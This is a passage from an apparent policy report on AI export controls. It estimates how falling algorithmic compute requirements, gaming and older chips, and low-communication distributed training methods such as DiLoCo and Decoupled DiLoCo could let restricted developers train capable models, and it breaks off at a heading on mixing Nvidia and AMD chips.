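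Most chips therefore probably retire because something better is available. An A100 draws 400 watts, or about 800 with its share of cooling and other equipment, which costs about $560 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Matching the speed of one H100 takes 3.2 A100s, which use nearly $1,800 of electricity a year, while B300s providing the same speed use about $800. The saving of $1,000 a year is small next to the $16,000 to $20,000 it costs to buy that much B300 capacity. An operator with spare power and floor space thus has little reason to scrap A100s, but an operator short of power does have a reason, because B300s do more than twice as much computing per watt.

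How long chips last matters for export controls because restricted buyers can't easily replace their chips, so they have a strong reason to run them until they fail. The last A100s that Chinese companies bought without a licence will be six years old in 2028, the last H800s in 2029 and the last H20s in 2031.

### What the specifications leave out

Specifications don't show how much of a chip's speed an operator can use. The estimates above assume that every chip runs at full speed or at the same round fraction of it. Gaming and workstation cards might do worse, since engineers have mostly worked on making training software run well on data-centre chips. IAPS listed practical obstacles to large clusters of gaming cards, including driver software and the cards' physical shape. Operators would also have limited access to support and warranties, because Nvidia's driver licence forbids using many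 of these cards in data centres. IAPS judged these problems manageable with a substantial engineering effort. That judgement is informed by interviews, and testing it would require a real cluster.

Runs on more chips stop more often. If RTX PRO 5500s failed at the same rate per chip as Meta's H100s, a run on 43,000 of them would stop about once every 70 minutes, compared with once every three hours for Meta. After each stop, the operator loses time reloading the last saved state. Connecting 43,000 cards also takes far more network equipment than connecting 10,000, and the cost estimates above don't include that.

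Sales totals don't show whether owners could pool their chips. This is a serious weakness for older chips in particular, because resold chips may be in small groups with many different owners. Whether such groups can train a model together depends on how well training works over slow connections. Finding that out takes experiments.

The calculations also measure AI capability by the amount of compute. IAPS, for example, described the stockpile it considered in terms of the models the chips could train, GPT-4 and a model of GPT-5's expected size. But as algorithms become more efficient, a stockpile that could at first only just reproduce GPT-4 could train a better model a few years later. How much better depends on how fast the algorithms improve, which cannot be estimated from the chips' specifications.

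## Trend measurements: how fast the compute needed falls

Estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient range from about twofold to ninefold a year, and the gap between the low and high estimates compounds to a very large difference over several years.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by picking a test score and comparing how much compute the first models needed to reach it with how much newer models need. They began with image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 per cent in seven years, a 44-fold improvement, or about 1.7-fold a year.

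Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year that is usually rounded to threefold. Their margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. They also found that bigger training runs contributed more to progress in those years than better algorithms did.

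Policy work still commonly uses the figure of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines it with a 1.3-fold yearly rise in the FLOP a dollar can buy. Together these cut the cost of reaching that ability about 3.9-fold a year, so inspectors would have to watch more and more hardware, or start with a lot of it. A buyer who can't get new chips benefits only from the threefold fall, which comes from better algorithms.

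### The sixfold estimate

Most AI tests stop being useful within a year or two because new models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers enough years to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. They then related ability to training compute F:

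C = k × ln(F) + b

Ho and colleagues estimated k, how much ability a developer gains from more compute, by comparing models that shared the same algorithms and data but differed in compute. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b, the quality of the algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. For the models with the best algorithms of their time, whatever their overall ability, the factor was about 9.

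The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first Llama generation gives a fivefold yearly improvement, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

With fixed compute, model ability rises by about 0.3 units a year on the same scale. GPT-4, as released in March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On this estimate, a stockpile just large enough to reproduce GPT-4 in early 2023 could train a model of GPT-5's ability about three and a half years later, in autumn 2026. At the low end of the range, 0.1 units a year, this would take about ten years, and at the high end, 0.5 units a year, about two.

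### Do small runs improve as fast?

Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for training runs of every size, but say they lack the data to test this. The assumption matters a great deal for gaming cards and old chips, whose owners would mostly train at small scale.

Small-scale experiments have found slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) studied language-model pre-training, starting from the LSTM, the standard type of language model before the transformer. Together, the improvements it tested cut the compute needed to match a modern model trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of only 7.9. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress mostly comes in rare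 jumps like these, a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to the next few years.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They judged the models by fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and the results were noisy. But because anyone can obtain the methods and data, the results are more relevant to a small or restricted developer than figures from the leading companies.

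In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that small runs would gain less because many new methods help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might save a tenth of the compute or less in a run of 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters in one of 10^25. Runs of 10^23 FLOP are far larger than those in either set of experiments, so the compute they need probably falls at a rate between 1.9-fold and the sixfold of the large models.

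### From 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a model with an ability that is dangerous in the wrong hands needs 10^25 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, 10^23 FLOP will be enough after ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs and public methods | 1.9-fold | 7.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 4.2 |
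| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best algorithms | 9-fold | 2.1 |

Running at 40 per cent of nominal speed, 100 H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in about a month. Replacing them would take 300 RTX 4090s by nominal speed, or 600 if slow links reduce performance as much as the earlier estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model suggests. At the launch price, the cards would cost between $480,000 and $960,000. A medium-sized company could afford that, and any government would find it very hard to notice such a small purchase.

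Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with a hundredth of its compute, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, from about October 2025. If it falls threefold a year, the date is about May 2027.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed some details in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

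*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

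A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for a little over three months at 40 per cent of nominal speed. Those chips are about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, so the number of chips alone would not stop a large Chinese company from attempting such a run. The company would also need the training methods, which are harder to get. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers. If he is right, another developer with the same compute would end up with a weaker model.

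Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, which may leave out the strongest. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN worried that unmonitored hardware might soon be enough for dangerous models (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods found since then would cut this to about 10^26. Even if he is right, a few tens of thousands of H100s could finish such runs within a year.

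Anthropic's data also show that pre-training loss, the usual measure of pre-training, misses part of the progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. The threefold estimate of 2024 was based on how well models predict text, so it would leave those gains out.

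The reverse also happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but progress on general measures of ability hasn't sped up to match. The reason is unsettled, and until it is known, a rate of progress measured by loss can't be assumed to match one measured by ability.

### What one gaming card can run

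Epoch AI has measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the abilities of the best models. It set a size limit for each generation of Nvidia's top gaming card, 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. These limits assume that each parameter is compressed to about 4 bits and that the card has room left for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI then fitted a trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) under the limit, and measured how far in time this trend lags, on average, behind the trend for the best models of any kind.

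| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing answers | 12.4 |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. The following July, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74 per cent.

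The data end in August 2025. For open models of any size, Epoch AI reports an average lag of only four months since January 2026, but the largest of these models need many cards. Ahmad Osman, a speaker at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in late 2027. He called the forecast conservative but gave no trend measurement to support it.

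Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. In Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60, but 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro against Claude's 77. The lag is also longest on LM Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for. A lag of about a year therefore seems a safer estimate than six months.

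Reasoning models need more memory because they write out long chains of thought before they answer, and their responses can average 20,000 tokens. Storing that many tokens takes about 15 gigabytes instead of 7, which cuts the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. However, an owner willing to accept slow answers can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory.

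This lag does not measure what gaming cards can train, because LG, Alibaba and OpenAI trained the models in Epoch AI's data on their own or rented clusters and then released the parameters. Epoch AI attributes the short lag partly to the growing scale of open-model training and partly to distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. If companies stopped releasing their models, owners of gaming cards would soon fall further behind, however good their hardware was.

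### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe what falling compute requirements do to the distance between large and small developers. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which benefits the largest investors as well. They reach each new ability first, and smaller developers arrive later.

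The estimates above can be used to calculate roughly how long a restricted developer would need to catch up. In this example, a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a restricted one with 10^24, which 1,000 H100s could supply in a month. Both have the same algorithms, and the restricted developer can never add chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the restricted developer starts 0.77 units behind in ability and needs 2.6 years to match the leader's present model.

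Whether the leader pulls further ahead depends on how fast its training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute alone would add 0.27 units a year to the lead, doubling it in three years to about 1.6 units, or nearly three years of frontier progress at the recent pace. Even so, the restricted developer would by then have passed the model that was the world's best at the start. If Kaplan is right that leaders can stay under 10^26 FLOP, the lead would remain at 0.77 units, because both sides would improve only through algorithms.

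Which effect matters more therefore depends on the harm a government fears. For a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, access matters more, because the victims are no safer if someone else has a better model. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in nine days at 40 per cent of its nominal speed. In military or commercial competition, the performance effect matters more, because the side with the stronger model often wins even if the weaker model is far better than last year's.

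Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions that shrink the leader's advantage, such as a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves results and everyone else has caught up. Leaders can also lose their advantage by releasing a model's parameters, as the gaming-card data show.

By contrast, secrecy would put the restricted developer above further behind for every month it has to wait for the leader's methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A government that relies on limiting chips therefore also depends on how well companies keep their algorithms secret, and export controls on hardware do little to help with that. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have also found efficiency gains of their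 own.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer short of training compute can partly make up for it by using more compute each time the model runs. Andy Jones measured this trade-off for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move, and more compute per move could likewise make up for less training.

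Language models can use long reasoning in place of some training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but o1 scores 2.28 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4o scores 1.77. With their average value of k, a developer would need about 20 times as much training compute to gain that much ability. The k values for individual Llama generations give a range of 13 to 70 times. Part of the gain comes from o1's extra reinforcement learning, and part from the thousands of tokens it can write before it answers.

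A small amount of extra training can make the trade possible. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 worked examples of long reasoning, which took less than half an hour on 16 H100s. In Epoch AI's data, the resulting model, s1-32B, scores 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for the original.

The sixfold estimate counts only training compute. The most capable models released from late 2024 onwards were all reasoning models, which use more compute at inference because they generate longer answers. Some of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from moving compute from training to inference. An owner of old chips who uses these gains to train a model with less compute would still need the extra compute to run it.

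A 24-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up about 13 gigabytes. Generating each token requires reading all of the parameters, which an RTX 5090 can do at most 138 times per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes just under 4 seconds and a 20,000-token answer takes nearly two and a half minutes. A company with a million requests a day would need 42 cards for the short answers and about 1,700 for the long ones if each card handled one request at a time. Batching requests lowers both numbers, as far as the card's memory allows.

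Replacing some training with longer reasoning suits permitted chips because it moves work from training, which slow links hold back, to decoding, where a chip like the H20 is faster than an H100. But longer reasoning can't supply facts that the model never learned, and every question needs the extra computation. A laboratory with 2,000 hard questions a day could answer them all at full length on four RTX 5090s. A company serving tens of millions of users would need a data centre full of chips, and would probably do better to train a stronger model instead.

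## Experiments: training over slow connections and on mixed chips

Owners of scattered chips can train a large model together only if the links between their machines can carry the traffic. In the standard method, data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. The sites then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that each site computes from its share. They average the gradients and use the result to update every copy, so all sites start the next batch from the same model.

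Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, calculated what this would mean over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second (Mbps). The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. A gradient has one number per parameter, and each site has to send one and receive one:

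(2 × 671 billion × 32 bits) ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

By the same arithmetic, the largest model that such a connection could synchronise in ten minutes per update has about 600 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2.

A business connection of 10 Gbps (billion bits per second) isn't nearly enough either. It could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in under a second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Large companies can avoid this limit by laying their own fibre. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Exchanging gradients would take about a quarter of a second after each 5-second step, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million,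 less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Nvidia has done something similar on a smaller scale, training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. It used some 3,000 chips in all and kept more than 96 per cent of its speed at a single site. A large Chinese company with permitted chips in several data centres could probably combine them in the same way, without a special algorithm, if it could get enough fibre between them, but developers without such connections need a training method that sends less data.

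### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It builds on local SGD, a much older idea in which several machines train separate copies of a model and average them from time to time. One round of DiLoCo goes like this:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
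2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and sends that change.
4. The sites average the changes and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

In symbols, θ stands for the parameters, t for the current step and M for the number of sites. The change at site m, and the average over all sites, are

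Δₘ = θ(t − H) − θₘ(t)

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

If the sites simply subtracted Δ from the old shared model, they would get the plain average of their copies, as in local SGD. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies a second, "outer" training step with momentum, which means that part of the earlier changes carries over into the next one. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the update is

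v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ(t) = θ(t − H) − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

where v is the running memory of past changes and η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The original experiments found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

The sites communicate once every H steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between communications with only a small loss of quality. Quality drops because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and their average is slightly worse than a single model trained on all the data.

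*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates how fast the links between sites must be. The table gives the link speed at which a site would spend half its time computing and half waiting for data.

| Model | Time per training step | Sync every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
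| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 seconds | 105 Gbps | 16 Gbps | 1.4 Gbps | 0.5 Gbps |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 26 seconds | 127 Gbps | 19 Gbps | 2.0 Gbps | 0.7 Gbps |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 20 seconds | 324 Gbps | 49 Gbps | 4.3 Gbps | 1.7 Gbps |

With 300 steps between exchanges, the largest model still needs a link nearly 30 times as fast as a home connection, but ordinary data centres already have links that fast. A site with a tenth of the computing power takes ten times as long over each step, so it needs only a tenth of the bandwidth. Slow links therefore hold back old chips less than new ones, although the run takes ten times as long unless more sites join.

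### Sending fewer bits and hiding the wait

Sites can also shrink each exchange, for example through quantisation, which means sending each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic fourfold, and going to 4 bits cuts it eightfold. Some researchers have tried sending a single bit per number, but nobody has shown that this works in large runs.

Another way is sparsification, in which a site sends only some of the changes, usually the largest. Sites that do this normally also use error feedback, where each site stores the difference between what it calculated and what it sent, and adds that to its next message. Small changes then arrive late instead of getting lost. A variant called DeMo, from the American company Nous Research, holds small changes back until they add up to something significant.

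Here is what the savings do to the 5,000 years of communication for DeepSeek-V3, if they multiply perfectly:

| Step | Saving | Communication time over a 60 Mbps link |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange gradients after every update, at 32 bits | none | 5,000 years |
| Exchange changes only every 100 steps | 100-fold | 50 years |
| Send 4 bits per number | 8-fold | 6 years |
| Send only the largest quarter of the changes | 4-fold | 1.6 years |
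| Exchange every 500 steps instead of every 100 | 5-fold | 4 months |

The last line is optimistic because a site that sends only a quarter of the changes must also send their positions in the model, and each reduction in data sent lowers quality somewhat. Still, the delay has fallen from thousands of years to a length that a patient developer could accept.

Basic DiLoCo also leaves chips idle, because the sites send everything at once and wait for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them one after another, which spreads the traffic evenly over the round. The chips continue training while a fragment is being sent and merge the result a few steps later. Together with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, this cut the required bandwidth by about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

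Epoch AI used INTELLECT-1, a public run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model, to estimate how far these methods could go over the same links. The machines in that run exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps, using 8 bits per value. Switching to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the changes would cut the traffic eightfold and allow a model eight times as large. Continuing to compute during the exchange would roughly double the size again.

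That second gain is small, even though the machines spent about 38 minutes computing for every 7 minutes exchanging data, because a larger model also calls for a larger cluster, which finishes each round sooner. If the model grows n-fold, the exchange takes 7 × n minutes and the computing takes 38 ÷ n^0.7 minutes. The two are equal when n is about 2.7, which Epoch AI rounds down to 2.

A model 16 times as large needs about 256 times the compute, because the best amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so bandwidth would start to limit training at around 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tested all these methods together, and expects some of them to fail at scale. The public run Covenant-72B has since applied sparse updates to a model with 72 billion parameters.

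### What more sites cost in quality

The quality of models trained with DiLoCo falls as the number of sites rises. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with both ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo. They used one, two, four or eight copies of the model to represent sites, synchronised the copies every 30 steps, and tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each combination.

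The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary training. Its last column roughly converts the eight-site result into compute, using the researchers' fitted curve for ordinary training. In that curve, loss falls with the 0.0953 power of model size and compute grows with the square of model size.

| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites | Extra compute needed to make up for eight sites |
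|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |

The penalty for training across several sites shrinks as models grow, and with two sites it disappears. With four sites, the trend may not continue as neatly as the fitted curves suggest. According to the curves, four sites should produce a better model than ordinary training beyond a few billion parameters, but when Charles and colleagues trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, four sites still did slightly worse in both cases. At 10 billion parameters the loss was 2.096, against 2.090 for ordinary training. The gap is small, equal to about 6 per cent of the compute, and may come from the settings, which the researchers predicted from smaller models instead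 of tuning again.

Synchronising less often also reduces quality. Loss rose slowly as the number of steps between exchanges increased, though it rose less for the larger models. Oddly, DiLoCo beat ordinary training even with a single copy of the model, where it saves no communication, so the outer momentum step seems useful in itself.

Epoch AI boils these results down to a single figure: going from one site to eight costs as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to train an equally good model. The extrapolation depends heavily on the fit. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, with N for the number of parameters:

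loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of the number of sites, M, compute has to grow in proportion to M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.24. Eight sites therefore need 1.6 times as much compute as one site, and 10,000 sites need nearly 9 times as much.

Both figures extrapolate a curve measured up to eight sites to more than a thousand times as many, so neither deserves much trust. DiLoCo divides each batch among the sites, and a batch of 63 million tokens split 10,000 ways leaves each site about 6,300 tokens per step, or roughly three of the text sequences that Charles and colleagues used. Updates computed from so little text would be very noisy. Larger batches would help, and DiLoCo handles them better than ordinary training does, but nobody has shown how large they can usefully get.

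A sixfold or ninefold penalty would also matter less than it sounds for a developer with plenty of idle hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the developer would make up a factor of 6 in about 20 months and a factor of 9 in two years.

### Splitting a model that no machine can hold

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most owners of gaming cards. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory at each site, or 134 H100s. It would take nearly 450 RTX 4090s.

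The alternative is model parallelism, in which each machine holds only a part of the model. SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, uses pipeline parallelism. One machine computes the first few layers and passes the results, called activations, to the machine that holds the next layers. The gradients travel back along the same chain. SWARM reroutes the work when a machine slows down or drops out, as machines on the internet often do.

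In this arrangement, doubling the width of the model (the number of values it uses to represent each token) doubles the data each machine sends per token but quadruples the arithmetic each machine does, so the links hold back large models less than small ones. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

For home connections, the law isn't nearly enough. Suppose each RTX 4090 holds one of the 80 layers of a model like Llama 3 70B, using about 14 of its 24 gigabytes of memory. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, the card could process about 25,000 tokens per second. For every token, it must send 8,192 activations forward and 8,192 gradients back, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per value. A 60 Mbps upload link can carry that for only about 230 tokens per second, so the card would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

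Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the internet, reduces this traffic directly. In its Protocol Models, each layer may pass on only activations that fit a small, fixed pattern, called a subspace, so the machines can send them using up to 100 times less data. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. In the example above, a full 100-fold saving would let the link carry about 23,000 tokens per second, almost as many as the card can process.

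One chain of 80 cards would still need about 20 years to process the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. A hundred chains could do it in two and a half months with 8,000 cards, but the cards that hold the same layer would then have to synchronize their copies, which would cause the same traffic and loss of quality as DiLoCo. Developers of mixture-of-experts models can also place different experts on different machines, as research systems such as Learning@home and SPES do.

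Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and a machine needs only a recent copy of the model to do that. In the asynchronous version, the copy may be two to five updates old, so machines can keep generating while they receive new parameters. Generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which suits permitted chips like the H20. The machines that update the model still need fast links among themselves.

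### Mixing chip generations in one run

The methods above mostly assume that all sites work at the same pace. If a run combined A100s and H100s, the H100s would have to wait for the slower A100s at every exchange. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this wait, and the team tested it on chips of different generations.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into independent groups, called learners, that each train their own copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors without AI chips and keeps the shared version. The model is split into 24 fragments. At every step the syncer merges the groups' versions of one fragment, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps. The groups keep training while a fragment is being sent, and overwrite their own version of it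 when the merged one arrives.

The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of groups, which was one in most of the tests. It then allows a short grace period for slower groups to join the merge. A merge has to finish within two training steps, so the grace period uses only the time left after the syncer has collected its first reports and moved the data. Groups that have been offline rejoin later and catch up from the others.

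Fast groups process more text than slow ones between merges, so the syncer weights each group's contribution:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A slow group that takes a third as many steps, with the same number of tokens per step, processes a third as many tokens, so its changes count a third as much.

For the mixed-chip test, the team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. Four groups ran on Google's TPU v5p chips and four on TPU v6e. (The paper's text has v5e for the second type, but its results table and Google's announcement both have v6e.) The groups contained different numbers of chips, to allow for differences in memory, and the slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest. The researchers then added another 10 per cent of artificial variation in speed. They compared three rules for merging:

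| Rule | Share of chip time doing useful work | Average score, text tests | Average score, vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one report plus a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without a grace period, the syncer usually merged the work of one group at a time, and the model became much worse, especially on images. The grace period recovered nearly all of the lost quality and kept every chip busy, so the chips did about 19 per cent more work per hour than when the syncer waited for every group. But on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, the model scored 12.2 with the grace period and 19.3 when the syncer waited.

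Douillard (2026) writes in Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* that training on mixed chip generations matched runs on a single type of chip. *Decoupled DiLoCo* itself compares against runs on the same mixed hardware that wait for all eight groups. The difference in baseline probably doesn't matter much for quality, because chip speed shouldn't affect what a model learns when every group waits for the others.

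Decoupled DiLoCo can also use hardware that is available for only part of a training run. In another test with a 2-billion-parameter model, four groups of chips worked throughout and up to twelve more joined during half of the work. With all twelve, the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary data parallelism. Adding only one or two groups slowed ordinary training, because sending them the model and exchanging gradients with them took more time than they saved. A developer who can borrow old chips only at night would gain much more from the decoupled version.

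The method was designed mainly to handle hardware failures, which are a bigger problem in clusters with many weak chips. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time. Google's announcement compares this with 27 per cent for ordinary training, but that figure is for a system that stops completely at each failure. A fairer comparison is the 58 per cent achieved by a system that can continue with fewer chips. As a rule of thumb, a run with eight groups loses about as much time to failures as an undivided run on an eighth of the chips. The 43,000 workstation cards needed to replace 10,000 H100s in training would therefore lose only as much time as an undivided cluster of about 5,400.

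In the failure tests, models with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens scored on average within about a point of models trained the ordinary way. After fine-tuning, the decoupled models scored about 3 points lower on a test of general knowledge and 5 to 12 points higher on school mathematics, which suggests that results for models this small are very noisy. Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention a contrary result by Acker and colleagues (2025), whose own version of DiLoCo trained worse models than data parallelism from the start.

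In the most realistic test, which Douillard describes in the announcement, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Data centres can often get that much bandwidth from existing internet connections. The run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation over the same links. In the team's simulation, training across eight data centres needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism.

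### Mixing Nvidia and AMD chips

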